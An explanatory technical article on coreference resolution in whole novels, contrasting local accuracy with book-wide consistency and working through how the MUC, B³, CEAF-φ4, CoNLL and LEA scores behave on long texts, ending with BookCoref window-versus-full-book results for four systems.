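# Local accuracy and global consistency when language models process long texts, and how to measure the difference

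## What it means to be right locally and inconsistent across a book

Coreference resolution is the task of finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same entity and grouping them together. Many other language processing tasks depend on it. In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, a chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cite a Spanish news article about a female professor. Spanish lets a writer drop the pronoun, so one sentence used the verb "dice" without a subject, and a machine translation system turned it into "he says". To translate it correctly, the system had to link the verb to the professor in the previous sentence.

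Computer programs now resolve references well over a page or two but much worse over a whole novel. A program can be right on nearly every page and still mix up the characters across the book.

### The task and its vocabulary

An invented sea novel begins, "Ruth Calder came aboard with her brother. The captain greeted the new surgeon and showed her to a cabin."

A *mention* is a word or phrase that refers to an entity. Counting only people, the passage has six mentions: "Ruth Calder", "her", "her brother", "the captain", "the new surgeon" and the final "her". Four of these refer to Ruth, and together they form a *coreference chain*, which many papers call a cluster. A mention's *antecedent* is the earlier mention of the same entity that it links back to. The antecedent of the final "her" is "the new surgeon", whose own antecedent is the "her" in "her brother". The brother and the captain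 are each mentioned once, so each forms a *singleton*, a chain with one mention. One mention can also contain another, as "her brother" contains "her", which refers to Ruth. A program has to find the mentions and then sort them into chains, and it can make mistakes at either step.

Suppose Ruth leaves the ship at the end of chapter 2 and returns in chapter 30, married, as Mrs Voss. A model that processes the whole book produces a chain of forty mentions for chapter 2 and another of sixty for chapter 30. Every mention in both chains refers to Ruth, but nothing connects the chains, so she appears in the output as two women. A proofreader checking any single page would find no mistake. But a scholar using the output to measure how much attention the novel gives each character would find two minor characters instead of one larger one, and a search for everything Ruth does would stop at chapter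 2. The reverse mistake, putting the captain of chapter 2 and a different captain from chapter 30 in one chain, is just as hard to spot from a single page.

Researchers measure local accuracy separately from consistency across a book by cutting texts into *windows*, stretches of consecutive text of fixed length. Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues (2025) use *BookCoref*, a collection of fully annotated novels, to test systems on windows of 1,500 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,500 of them fill a little over four printed pages.) They write that one system "is locally accurate but lacks full-book consistency", the same problem as in Ruth's case.

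Annotators have to decide what "the same person" means over such distances, which is harder in novels than in news. In *Great Expectations*, Pip meets a convict as a boy and years later receives support from an unknown benefactor. Near the end, the convict and the benefactor turn out to be the same man. Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019) use this case to explain their rule in *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*. If a reader can work out at any point in the story that two figures are the same person, all their mentions belong in one chain, including the earlier ones. Under that rule, some correct links have no support on the page where the mention appears.

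### Why the local part is easy

Pronouns are the main reason a model can be right locally and inconsistent across a book. In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau (2025) annotated every mention of a character in three complete French novels dating from 1731 to 1923. Pronouns made up 74.95% of the mentions, and the rest were split about evenly between names and noun phrases like "the new surgeon". For 95% of pronouns, the nearest antecedent was at most 7 mentions back. For names and noun phrases, the same 95% threshold reached 270 mentions, and for 1% of them the nearest antecedent was more than 1,700 mentions back.

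The novels average 95,058 tokens and 13,178 mentions, or about one mention every seven tokens. Seven mentions therefore span about 50 tokens, or a couple of sentences. A run of 270 mentions spans nearly 2,000 tokens, which is more than a BookCoref window holds, and 1,700 mentions span about 12,000 tokens, an eighth of the average novel.

The very long links are also rare, at about 33 per novel, or 1% of the roughly 3,300 mentions that are names or noun phrases. A program could miss all of them and still attach more than 99% of the book's mentions correctly. But missing even one can split a character's chain in two. When a character disappears for an eighth of a novel and returns, one such link may be all that connects the two appearances. If the program misses it and nothing later reconnects them, every "she" after the return goes into a new chain, correctly grouped with its neighbours but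 separated from the character's mentions in chapter 2.

The pattern comes from how people write. Jurafsky and Martin explain that writers use a pronoun only when the entity is already prominent in the reader's mind, and that pronouns usually refer to something introduced no more than one or two sentences back. When a character returns after ten chapters, the writer uses a name or a description instead.

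In an earlier study of English fiction, Bamman and colleagues annotated about 2,000 words from each of 100 works, a corpus called LitBank. They found 95% of pronouns within 9 mentions of their nearest antecedent, 95% of names within 78, and 95% of common nouns within 101. The pronoun figure is nearly the same in the whole French novels, but the figure for names and noun phrases is roughly three times as high, at 270. One would expect this increase from length alone, since a 2,000-word excerpt cannot contain a 12,000-word link, although the two corpora also differ in language and LitBank includes places and vehicles as well as people.

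References become harder to process as the antecedent gets farther away, even within a page. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) used 16 short texts from a 1987 reading experiment, in which an average of either 5.6 or 15.2 sentences separated an expression from its antecedent. They measured the *surprisal* of five language models on these texts. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, and is a common proxy for human reading time. All five models showed higher surprisal at the longer distance, where people also read more slowly. Yet two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B, answered questions about the antecedent so well that the test could not detect an effect of distance. Fifteen sentences is about a page, so the results are consistent with models handling local references easily,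 but the experiment did not test references to something thirty chapters earlier.

To stay consistent over a book, a model mostly has to keep track of a handful of people. For half of all entities in LitBank, the first and last mentions fall within 173 tokens of each other, about half a printed page, but most mentions belong to entities whose mentions span the excerpt. The distance in words from an entity's first mention to its last is its *entity range*. Bourgois and Poibeau measured this distance in tokens and found an average of 17,529 per character, with a maximum of 115,369 in a novel of 115,415 tokens.

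Important characters can also go unmentioned for a while. In the LitBank excerpt from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, mentions of the painter Basil Hallward stop and resume several times, and in the excerpt from *Gulliver's Travels*, even the narrator goes unmentioned for several hundred words. These gaps occur within 2,000 words, and they can be much longer in a whole novel.

A window sometimes lacks the information needed to resolve a reference. Martinelli and colleagues found this when they annotated novels automatically, one window at a time. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the phrase "his sister" occurs in a window that never names Georgiana Darcy. Their program built each character's chain of mentions starting from the places where the character is named, so it left the phrase unattached. It linked the phrase to her only on a second pass, which processed ten windows together.

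### Why annotated texts have been short

Researchers train coreference programs on texts annotated by hand and test them on others. Until recently nearly all of these texts were short, because long ones are harder to annotate. At each new mention, an annotator must recall who has already appeared. A longer text has more candidates, and they lie further back, so the effort grows with length, as Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*.

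Annotation projects have dealt with this by splitting long documents. OntoNotes, the most widely used corpus, covers news, conversation, web pages and Bible text. Its makers split long documents into parts, had each part annotated separately, and treated the parts as independent documents. In the reference labels, a guest who speaks in both the first and second parts of a broadcast is therefore two different people.

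*LongtoNotes* (Shridhar, Monath and colleagues, 2022) rejoined the separate parts of OntoNotes documents. For each coreference chain in a new part, an annotator saw the earlier parts with their chains in colour and either chose the one that matched or marked the chain as new. Each decision took longer as documents grew, and the annotation took 400 hours in total. The average length of broadcast conversations rose from 511 tokens to 4,071. The rejoined corpus has 178 mentions that are more than 5,000 tokens from their antecedents, while OntoNotes had none.

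They also checked whether a program could have joined the chains. This comes close to a direct test of the gap between local accuracy and global consistency, because the chains inside each part were already right and only the links between parts were missing. Scored from 0 to 100 against the human result, a program that matched strings of text got 61 and an older rule-based system from Stanford got 69. Human annotators made the same decision 90% of the time. The programs' scores are not strictly comparable with that percentage, and neither program was state of the art even in 2022, but the job clearly required more than matching names.

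LitBank annotates only about 2,000 words of each novel. Other projects use long texts but limit how far back an annotator may look, to 13 sentences in one family of ancient-language corpora. Novák and colleagues warn that a long document may therefore contain no long chains. Whole-book annotation has become feasible mainly because projects annotate only characters, who account for 83.1% of the mentions in LitBank. Even so, three experts needed around 120 hours to annotate two novels, 194,280 words in all, for BookCoref. Bourgois and Poibeau report about 40 hours per 100,000 tokens when a program marks the mentions first and a person corrects them.

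Martinelli and colleagues give figures that show how much the resulting corpora differ. "Gold" labels in the table were made by people, while "silver" labels come from an automatic pipeline.

| Corpus | Documents | Mean length (tokens) | Mean mentions per chain | Mean distance between mentions of one chain (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 3,493 | 467 | 4.3 | 140 |
| LitBank | 100 | 2,105 | 4.1 | 480 |
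| BookCoref gold | 3 | 76,419 | 359 | 34,880 |

The last column averages the distance between every pair of mentions in a chain, rather than the distance to the nearest antecedent. A pronoun in chapter 30 may be five words from its antecedent and 100,000 from the character's first appearance, and only the pairwise average reflects the longer distance. In BookCoref gold, the typical pair is 23 windows apart. That figure mostly describes the main characters, because long chains contribute far more pairs than short ones, and it comes from only three books (*Animal Farm*, *Siddhartha* and *Pride and Prejudice*). Still, the distance in OntoNotes is 250 times shorter. LitBank, for years the standard "long" corpus, is much closer to OntoNotes than to a book. The 770 English works of fiction that Bourgois and Poibeau counted in the Standard Ebooks library average 107,604 tokens, about fifty times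 the length of a LitBank excerpt.

### The two families of model

Most dedicated coreference systems are built on an *encoder*, a model that takes in a stretch of text all at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. Researchers add a smaller component that uses these numbers to score which phrases are mentions and which mentions refer to the same thing. They then *fine-tune* the combined model by training it further on texts annotated for coreference, such as those in OntoNotes or LitBank.

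Encoders have a limit on input length. The usual design compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. In the 2026 shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same test data, the encoder-based neural entries processed at most 512 to 2,560 tokens at a time. Martinelli and colleagues estimate that training one strong system, Maverick, on a single book of 300,000 tokens would need more than 1,200 gigabytes of graphics memory, while their own card had 24. An encoder therefore has to process a novel in pieces, and a further step has to connect them.

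The other family is the generative large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude, which writes text one token at a time. To resolve coreference with one, people usually have it copy the passage with a numbered tag on each mention, so that every reference to Ruth has the same number. They can fine-tune the model for this or prompt it with instructions and a few worked examples. In the same competition, the best fine-tuned language model scored 74.32 out of 100 and the best encoder-based system scored 77.11, averaged over 27 datasets of mostly short texts. The gap had been 13 points a year earlier.

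Language models can take longer inputs, and those in the competition accepted between 3,072 and 200,000 tokens. But rewriting a text with tags at least doubles the length a model must handle, and Martinelli and colleagues estimate that doing this for the longest book in BookCoref gold would require more than 300,000 tokens. A language model can also skip the markup and answer questions about the book directly, so that only the reading counts toward the limit.

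## How coreference scores are calculated and how they behave on long texts

Researchers score a coreference program by comparing its chains with reference chains that people made for the same text. *Recall* is the share of the reference that the program recovered, and *precision* is the share of its output that is correct. The *F1* combines them as 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. It is not obvious what to count when scoring chains, because a program can find all of a character's mentions but split them between two chains.

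Three answers became standard: MUC, B³ and CEAF-φ4. On a whole book they can differ by more than 90 points for the same output.

Suppose a novel mentions Ruth Calder 1,000 times, 20 times in each of 50 windows. The three hand-annotated BookCoref novels average about 51 windows. A program makes no errors within any window but never links mentions across windows, so it outputs 50 chains of 20 mentions for her. Each window scored alone gets 100 on every measure. A *full-book score* compares the 50 chains with the single reference chain.

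### MUC counts missing links

*A Model-Theoretic Coreference Scoring Scheme* (Vilain, Burger and colleagues, 1995) introduced MUC, a score devised for the Message Understanding Conference and named after it. Joining *n* mentions into one chain takes *n* − 1 links, and many different sets of links produce the same chain. An earlier method compared the program's links with the annotator's one by one, so the result depended on which of these equivalent sets the annotator had written down. MUC instead counts the fewest links needed to repair the output. For a reference chain K, |K| is the number of mentions and parts(K) is the number of pieces into which the output divides the chain, with any mention missing from the output counted as a separate piece.

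MUC recall = Σ (|K| − parts(K)) / Σ (|K| − 1), summed over the reference chains

Precision uses the same formula with the reference and the output swapped. If the reference is {A, B, C, D} and the output is {A, B} and {C, D}, the output has two of the three necessary links, so recall is 2/3. Both of its links are correct, so precision is 2/2.

Ruth's chain needs 999 links and the output contains 950 of them, so recall is (1,000 − 50) / 999 = 95.1%. Every link in the output is right, so precision is 100%. The F1 is 97.5%.

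MUC gives every link the same value, which critics objected to early on. In *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference*, Baldwin, Morton and colleagues (1998) took a text with reference chains of five, two and five mentions. One output wrongly joins a chain of five to the chain of two, and another wrongly joins the two chains of five. The second mistake confuses far more mentions, yet MUC precision is 90% in both cases. MUC also gives no credit for correctly leaving singletons alone, because they have no links. Baldwin, Morton and colleagues considered MUC suited to applications that use one coreference relation at a time, rather than whole chains.

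MUC also gives higher scores to outputs that merge too many entities. In *On Coreference Resolution Performance Metrics*, Luo (2005) adjusted a program to produce fewer and fewer entities on the conference's test set. MUC F1 rose from 85.1 at 561 entities to 90.2 at 113, although the true number was close to 483.

### B³ scores each mention

Baldwin and colleagues set out B³ as the remedy. Each mention gets its own recall, the share of its reference chain that shares an output chain with it. Averaging over all M reference mentions gives:

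B³ recall = (1/M) Σ |K ∩ R|² / |K|, summed over every pair of a reference chain K and an output chain R

The overlap is squared because each of the |K ∩ R| shared mentions scores |K ∩ R| / |K|. Swapping K and R gives precision. In the example with chains of five, two and five mentions, B³ precision is 76% for the smaller mistake and 58% for the larger.

Each of Ruth's 1,000 mentions is in an output chain that contains 20 of them, so recall is 20 / 1,000 = 2%. Precision is 100%, so F1 is 2 × 0.02 / 1.02 = 3.9%.

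In 1998, Baldwin and colleagues saw a milder version of this gap in their own program on short newswire texts. Its recall was 45% under MUC and 31% under B³, and they traced the difference to the program's failure to connect large chains.

Under B³, a program that puts every mention in the text into one chain gets 100% recall, and one that links nothing gets 100% precision. Luo attributed this flaw to the way B³ lets one output chain earn credit against several reference chains.

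### CEAF-φ4 pairs off whole characters

Luo's own measure, CEAF, allows each chain to count only once. It pairs reference chains with output chains, at most one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The variant in common use measures similarity with φ4:

φ4(K, R) = 2 |K ∩ R| / (|K| + |R|)

As *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023) explains, the simpler φ3 just counts shared mentions, while φ4 normalises that count into an F1 for the pair. Identical chains score 1. If Φ is the total over the best pairing, then:

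CEAF-φ4 recall = Φ / number of reference chains
CEAF-φ4 precision = Φ / number of output chains

The program split Ruth's mentions into 50 chains, and only one of them can pair with her reference chain. That chain contains a fiftieth of her mentions, so the similarity is 40 / 1,020 = 0.039. Recall is therefore 3.9%, and precision is 0.039 / 50 = 0.08%. The F1 is 0.15%, or about 0.2%.

CEAF-φ4 gives every chain equal weight, whatever its size, so missing the protagonist lowers recall as much as missing a porter who appears twice. It also ignores anything correct in unmatched chains, which can produce odd rankings. If the program deleted 49 of Ruth's 50 chains, its CEAF-φ4 would rise from 0.15 to 3.9.

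### The average and LEA

The CoNLL F1 is the unweighted average of the three F1 values. For Ruth it is (97.5 + 3.9 + 0.2) / 3 = 33.9. The score is named after the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning, whose 2011 and 2012 competitions ranked systems by it, and it was still the main score in the 2026 competition that Novák and colleagues ran.

Moosavi and Strube (2016), in *Which Coreference Evaluation Metric Do You Trust?*, argue that averaging three unreliable scores (MUC, B³ and CEAF-φ4) does not make a reliable one. They tested the scores on altered output from a leading system. First they removed 1,075 mentions that had no correct link. This can only improve the output, but CEAF-φ4 fell from 57.1 to 53.3. Then they added 1,350 pairs of wrongly linked mentions to the original output, and both B³ and CEAF-φ4 rose. Only MUC moved in the right direction both times. B³ and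 CEAF-φ4 fail because they give a little credit for having a mention in the output, even if it is linked to the wrong things.

Their alternative, LEA (Link-Based Entity-Aware metric), gives credit only for correct links. A chain of *n* mentions contains link(*n*) = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, and LEA measures the share of those pairs that the output keeps together, weighting each chain by its size:

LEA recall = Σ |K| × (Σ link(|K ∩ R|) / link(|K|)) / Σ |K|

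The inner sum runs over output chains, and the outer sums run over reference chains. Precision is calculated the same way, with the output and reference chains swapped. A singleton counts as having one link, to itself.

Ruth's 1,000 mentions form 499,500 pairs. Each of the 50 output chains holds 190 of them, so the output keeps 50 × 190 = 9,500 pairs, or 1.9%. With perfect precision, the F1 is 3.7. The B³ score is almost the same because *n*(*n* − 1) is very close to *n*² for long chains. The flaw that Moosavi and Strube found therefore does not explain the low B³ score on this book, since a score built to avoid that flaw is about as low.

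### What happens as the book gets longer

The same program can be run on books of different lengths, with Ruth always mentioned 20 times per window and her chain always broken at every boundary:

| Windows | Ruth's mentions | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 | CoNLL F1 | LEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 98.7 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 97.7 | 18.2 | 3.3 | 39.7 | 17.4 |
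| 50 | 1,000 | 97.5 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 33.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 97.5 | 2.0 | below 0.1 | 33.2 | 1.9 |

MUC barely changes with length because nearly all of the links it counts are local. Each new window adds 19 links inside itself and one to the previous window. The program finds the 19 and misses the one, so recall levels off at 95% as the book gets longer.

For each mention, B³ recall is the share of the whole chain that falls in the same predicted piece. This share shrinks as the book gets longer, because the chain grows while each piece stays at 20 mentions. For a chain cut into *w* equal pieces, the B³ F1 is 2 / (*w* + 1). The CEAF-φ4 F1 is the square of that, 4 / (*w* + 1)². It falls faster because the best piece covers less of Ruth's chain and the number of spurious characters also rises.

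The average hides most of this. MUC contributes 32.5 of Ruth's 33.9 points. A program with no consistency across windows can therefore get a CoNLL F1 in the low thirties, which someone used to other kinds of test might take to mean that a third of its answers were right. Martinelli and colleagues found the same spread on real novels, with MUC near 80 and CEAF-φ4 below 10 for systems they had not retrained on books.

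### Exchanged, split and merged characters

Now suppose Ruth and her brother have 500 mentions each, ten per window, and the program swaps their identities halfway through. One output chain holds Ruth's first 250 mentions and her brother's last 250, and the other holds the rest. Coreference within each window is still perfect, because the program never confuses the two people inside a window.

- **MUC:** each reference chain lies in two pieces, so recall is (498 + 498) / (499 + 499) = 99.8%. Precision is the same, and so is the F1.
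- **B³:** each mention shares its output chain with 250 of its 500 true companions and 250 strangers. Recall, precision and F1 are all 50.
- **CEAF-φ4:** each pairing has a similarity of 2 × 250 / 1,000 = 0.5, so the F1 is 50.
- **CoNLL F1:** (99.8 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 66.6. LEA is 49.9.

Crediting Ruth with everything the brother does in the second half of the novel may be worse for a reader than splitting her into 50 pieces, which can at least be gathered up. Yet the CoNLL F1 is almost twice as high when the two characters are merged this way.

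The program can also make two simpler errors. It can split Ruth's 1,000 mentions into two chains of 500, or it can merge two captains with 500 mentions each into one chain. If one captain appears only in the first half of the novel and the other only in the second, the merge again leaves no mistake within any window.

| Error | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 | CoNLL F1 | B³ recall | B³ precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
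| One chain cut in half | 99.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 70.4 | 50 | 100 |
| Two equal chains merged | 99.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 70.4 | 100 | 50 |

When a 1,000-mention chain is cut into two chains of 500, MUC recall is 998/999 and B³ recall is 500/1,000. CEAF-φ4 matches the full chain with one of the halves, at a similarity of 1,000/1,500 = 0.667, so recall is 0.667 and precision is 0.333. Moosavi and Strube published the same case with an eight-mention chain cut into two chains of four, which had F1 scores of 92.3 on MUC, 66.7 on B³ and 44.4 on CEAF-φ4. The longer chain has the same B³ and CEAF-φ4 F1 scores but a higher MUC score, because one missing link out of 999 lowers recall less than one out of seven.

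The two rows match because swapping the reference and the output turns a merge into a split, and F1 treats recall and precision alike. Only the separate recall and precision values show which error occurred, and CoNLL F1 does not include them.

The position of a break also affects the scores, some more than others. If the program splits off only Ruth's last 20 mentions instead of half of them, B³ rises to 98.0, but CEAF-φ4 rises only to 66.0 because there is still one character too many. MUC stays at 99.9. Moosavi and Strube ran this kind of test on an entity of 20 mentions and found that B³ was higher for a 5-3-2 split of a smaller entity than for a 16-4 split of the larger one, while CEAF and LEA were lower. They admit that people would also find such cases hard to rank.

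### The case against these scores for novels

*How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (Duron-Tejedor, Amsili and Poibeau, 2023) argues that the standard scores are uninformative for fiction and can mislead, partly because the OntoNotes corpus differs from novels. An average OntoNotes document has 56 mentions in 13 chains. The French novel *Manon Lescaut* has 11,888 mentions, and its chains average 83 mentions, excluding singletons. Nearly half of the novel's mentions refer to one man, the Chevalier des Grieux. The paper concludes that a program's result on OntoNotes does little to predict how it will do on fiction. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives reason to doubt that results carry over even among shorter texts, because models rank differently from one coreference benchmark to another and the benchmarks define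 coreference differently.

They also object that nobody can interpret the numbers. They cite a toy text with two chains and seven mentions on which the same output scores 0.40 on MUC, 0.46 on B³ and 0.52 on CEAF. (Moosavi and Strube's recall and precision for LEA on that example give an F1 of about 0.28.) They say that averaging such different quantities is probably worse than keeping them separate. A literary scholar wants to know which kinds of chain a program handles well, and a single number doesn't show that.

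Their proposal is to score three groups separately:

- **Long chains**, especially those that include a name, which usually belong to the main characters.
- **Singletons**, which matter for counting a novel's population but are hardly coreference at all.
- **The remaining chains**, mostly unnamed background figures. Some of these have no certain answer. If a novel mentions "the coachman" several times, it may not be possible to say whether it is one coachman or several.

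The paper does not try the scheme on a program's output, but its figures for *Manon Lescaut* allow a test. If a program broke des Grieux's chain at every 1,500-token boundary and got everything else right, he would become 52 people over the novel's 77,232 tokens. The test assumes that his mentions make up exactly half of the 11,832 that are not singletons and are spread evenly through the book.

Only 51 of 11,689 links would be missing, so the MUC F1 would be 99.8. B³ recall would be 1/52 for his half of the mentions and 1 for the other half, giving an F1 of 67.5. The 142 other chains would match perfectly under CEAF-φ4, giving an F1 of 2 × 142.04 / (143 + 194) = 84.3. The three scores would average to a CoNLL F1 of 83.9.

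That is a good score, since Martinelli and colleagues put current systems at around 80 on OntoNotes and LitBank. Yet the novel's hero would still be split into 52 clusters, the same error that scored 33.9 when Ruth was the only character. The score is higher only because it now includes the other characters.

Duron-Tejedor, Amsili and Poibeau are right about this, and their scheme would detect the problem. When des Grieux is scored separately, his scores are 99.6 on MUC, 3.8 on B³ and 0.1 on CEAF-φ4, while the minor characters score 100.

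How many characters the annotators include also changes the result. In BookCoref they marked only people on a prepared list, about 22 per book. If the protagonist had half the mentions in such a book and their chain were broken in the same way, CEAF-φ4 would fall to about 45 and the CoNLL F1 to about 71. Baldwin and colleagues described a second version of B³, for web search, that weights every chain equally rather than every mention. It would give 99.7 instead of 67.5 on the *Manon Lescaut* example. They thought the weighting should depend on the task, and Duron-Tejedor and colleagues made a similar argument a quarter of a century later.

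The scheme does not specify how to sort the program's own chains into groups. This matters most when the program has split one character's mentions across several chains. If the chains are sorted by length, des Grieux's fragments, of about 114 mentions each, might still count as long, but Ruth's fragments of 20 would be grouped with the background figures. Sorting them by the reference chain they came from avoids this, although a chain that merges a hero with a coachman then belongs to two groups. Grouping shows whose chain is wrong, but recall and precision are still needed to show what kind of error the program made. Ruth and her brother both have long chains, so exchanging them still scores 66.6, and splitting and merging main characters both still score 70.4.

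### Whether a low full-book score is unfair

Martinelli and colleagues ask whether models really do worse on full books or whether the scores penalise the same predictions more heavily. They scored the same output both ways and describe the traditional scores as "biased towards lower performances" on full books.

Ruth's case suggests that "biased" is the wrong word for most of the drop, because the window and book scores measure different things. The same output scores 100 by window, because window scoring leaves out the missing links, and 33.9 by book. Someone who clicks on a mention of Ruth and asks for all the others gets 2% of them, which is exactly the B³ recall.

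MUC is also valid as a measure of how much repair work is left, which here is 49 links. An editor could merge the 50 chains in a few minutes, because each contains a recognisable "Ruth". The score of 97.5 is therefore reasonable for the editor but useless to a scholar who plans to run the program on 500 novels without reading them.

The size of a full-book score is less reliable than the direction in which it moves. CEAF-φ4 can improve when a program discards correct output. Scores also fall as texts get longer, even if the program remains equally reliable. Suppose a program loses track of Ruth once every ten windows. In a 50-window novel, she is split into five pieces and the CoNLL F1 is 48.1. In a 100-window novel, she is split into ten and the score is 40.4. The program makes mistakes at the same rate in both, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lower score that it handles the longer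 book worse. It is fairer to compare two programs on the same book, preferably using B³ or LEA and reporting recall and precision separately.

Agreement between human annotators would show how high a program can be expected to score, but the available figures come from short passages. Bourgois and Poibeau had 5,000 tokens from each of three novels annotated twice. The two sets of annotations agreed at 96.4 on MUC, 91.0 on B³ and 71.7 on CEAF-φ4, an average of 86.4. Bourgois and Poibeau attribute the low CEAF-φ4 score to different decisions about long chains and to ambiguous cases such as plurals. So a program that scores 72 on CEAF-φ4 may be doing about as well as a person, at least on passages of a few thousand words.

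Martinelli and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 2,000 words and report only the MUC score, 96.1. They describe their automatic annotation's score of 93.3 on complete novels as comparable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a program that swapped two main characters halfway through a book could score 99.8 on MUC. Neither team had two people independently annotate the same whole novel, so it is not known how closely two careful readers would agree on who is who throughout a book.

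## Scoring whole-book output one window at a time

A system can get a low full-book score because it mixes up characters within each page, or because it gets each page right but fails to link mentions of the same character across pages. To find out which, Martinelli and colleagues scored the same systems in three ways on the same three novels.

### The test novels

BookCoref gold consists of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, Hermann Hesse's *Siddhartha* and Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, which together have about 229,000 tokens, 23,500 mentions and 67 chains. Guo, Hu and colleagues annotated *Animal Farm* for *Dual Cache for Long Document Neural Coreference Resolution* (2023) because they needed a long text to test their system on. The novel has 35,000 tokens but only 1,705 mentions, 7% of the total. Martinelli and colleagues annotated the other two novels.

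The annotators marked every name, noun phrase, personal pronoun and possessive pronoun that refers to someone on the novel's list of characters. They marked only the longest phrase, so "the Right Honourable Lady Catherine de Bourgh" is a single mention. They skipped expressions that refer to several characters, such as "they" for Jane and Elizabeth Bennet.

Working from a list probably makes the annotation more consistent, since an annotator late in *Pride and Prejudice* only has to choose from a couple of dozen names.

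But the list also lowers the scores of systems that learned a broader task. If a system correctly groups every mention of Pemberley, Mr Darcy's house, the whole chain counts as an error because the reference contains no houses. Three of the four systems in the test learned coreference from LitBank, which includes places and vehicles, so their scores without further training are low partly for a reason unrelated to the books' length. Novák and colleagues also left BookCoref out of their 2026 competition because it covers only characters. Including such corpora would have required substantial changes to the evaluation, which there was no time to make.

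### The three settings

The procedure has four steps:

1. Martinelli and colleagues cut each novel and its reference chains into consecutive windows of 1,500 tokens. Their released test set has 152 of these windows.
2. For the *full-book score*, the system reads a whole novel, and they compare its chains with the reference chains for the whole novel.
3. For the *window-restricted score*, they keep that output and do not run the system again. In each window they ignore every mention outside it, and compare what remains of the system's chains with what remains of the reference chains.
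4. For the *split-input score*, the system reads each window as if it were a complete document, and they compare its chains with the reference chains for that window.

The paper and the dataset's documentation leave out two details of the window scoring, so anyone repeating the test would have to get them from the scoring code. One is how it treats characters mentioned only once in a window. BookCoref's gold annotations have no singletons at book level, but cutting up the books creates them, and the documentation specifies only that each window keeps its own chains. Suppose three characters in a window have 40, 20 and one mention, and a system finds the first two chains but misses the third character. CEAF-φ4 is 80 and the CoNLL F1 is 93.1 if singletons count, but every score is 100 if the scorer drops them.

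Discarding lone mentions can lower a system's score substantially. Martinelli, Gatti and Navigli (2025), in *xCoRe*, tested a system that discards singletons (entities mentioned only once) in each small piece of text before joining the pieces. It scored 42.8 on BookCoref, against 67.0 for the best system, and they attribute the low score to the discarded mentions.

The paper also doesn't explain how the 152 window scores were combined into one. On full books, Dual cache trained on BookCoref scored 52.6 on *Animal Farm*, 47.9 on *Pride and Prejudice* and 68.9 on *Siddhartha*. These average 56.5, but the paper reports an overall score of 52.5, so the scorer apparently adds up the counts from all three books before calculating the score. If it does the same with windows, those with many character mentions, such as a crowded ballroom scene, affect the result more than those with few.

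### The results

Longdoc goes through a text adding each new mention to a growing set of chains. Dual cache is a version of Longdoc that keeps only a limited number of chains in memory. Maverick-xl compares each mention with the earlier ones across the whole book, and BookNLP is a software library popular with literary scholars. Martinelli and colleagues ran all four as released, then fine-tuned the three that allow it, using automatically labelled novels split into windows of 1,500 tokens.

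The table gives the CoNLL F1 in each setting and the differences between settings.

| System | Full-book | Window-restricted | Split-input | Window-restricted minus full-book | Split-input minus window-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Off the shelf* | | | | | |
| BookNLP | 42.2 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 10.8 | −2.4 |
| Longdoc | 46.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| Dual cache | 42.5 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
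| Maverick-xl | 41.2 | 54.3 | 66.5 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | | | |
| Longdoc | 67.0 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Dual cache | 52.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 22.7 | 2.1 |
| Maverick-xl | 61.0 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 12.4 | 8.8 |

The ranking of systems changes between single windows and whole novels. Fine-tuned Maverick-xl scores about five points higher than the others when it processes one window at a time, but six points lower than Longdoc when both process whole novels. A researcher who tested only on short passages would choose the wrong system for novels.

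The three scores behind each average change very differently. Each cell in the next table gives the full-book, window-restricted and split-input scores, in that order.

| System | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Off the shelf* | | | |
| BookNLP | 83.1 / 81.3 / 81.1 | 40.9 / 54.3 / 52.3 | 2.4 / 23.4 / 18.7 |
| Longdoc | 79.9 / 80.3 / 80.7 | 52.1 / 64.2 / 63.8 | 7.9 / 34.2 / 39.0 |
| Dual cache | 82.3 / 82.6 / 82.9 | 41.0 / 67.4 / 67.8 | 4.2 / 41.3 / 43.9 |
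| Maverick-xl | 81.2 / 80.9 / 83.8 | 35.6 / 55.9 / 69.5 | 6.1 / 26.2 / 46.1 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| Longdoc | 93.5 / 80.8 (probably 91.1) / 91.2 | 62.4 / 75.3 / 74.9 | 45.3 / 62.2 / 65.7 |
| Dual cache | 92.5 / 90.7 / 91.2 | 48.0 / 73.5 / 74.5 | 16.9 / 61.4 / 66.2 |
| Maverick-xl | 94.3 / 91.7 / 92.7 | 55.3 / 72.8 / 82.2 | 33.4 / 55.6 / 71.9 |

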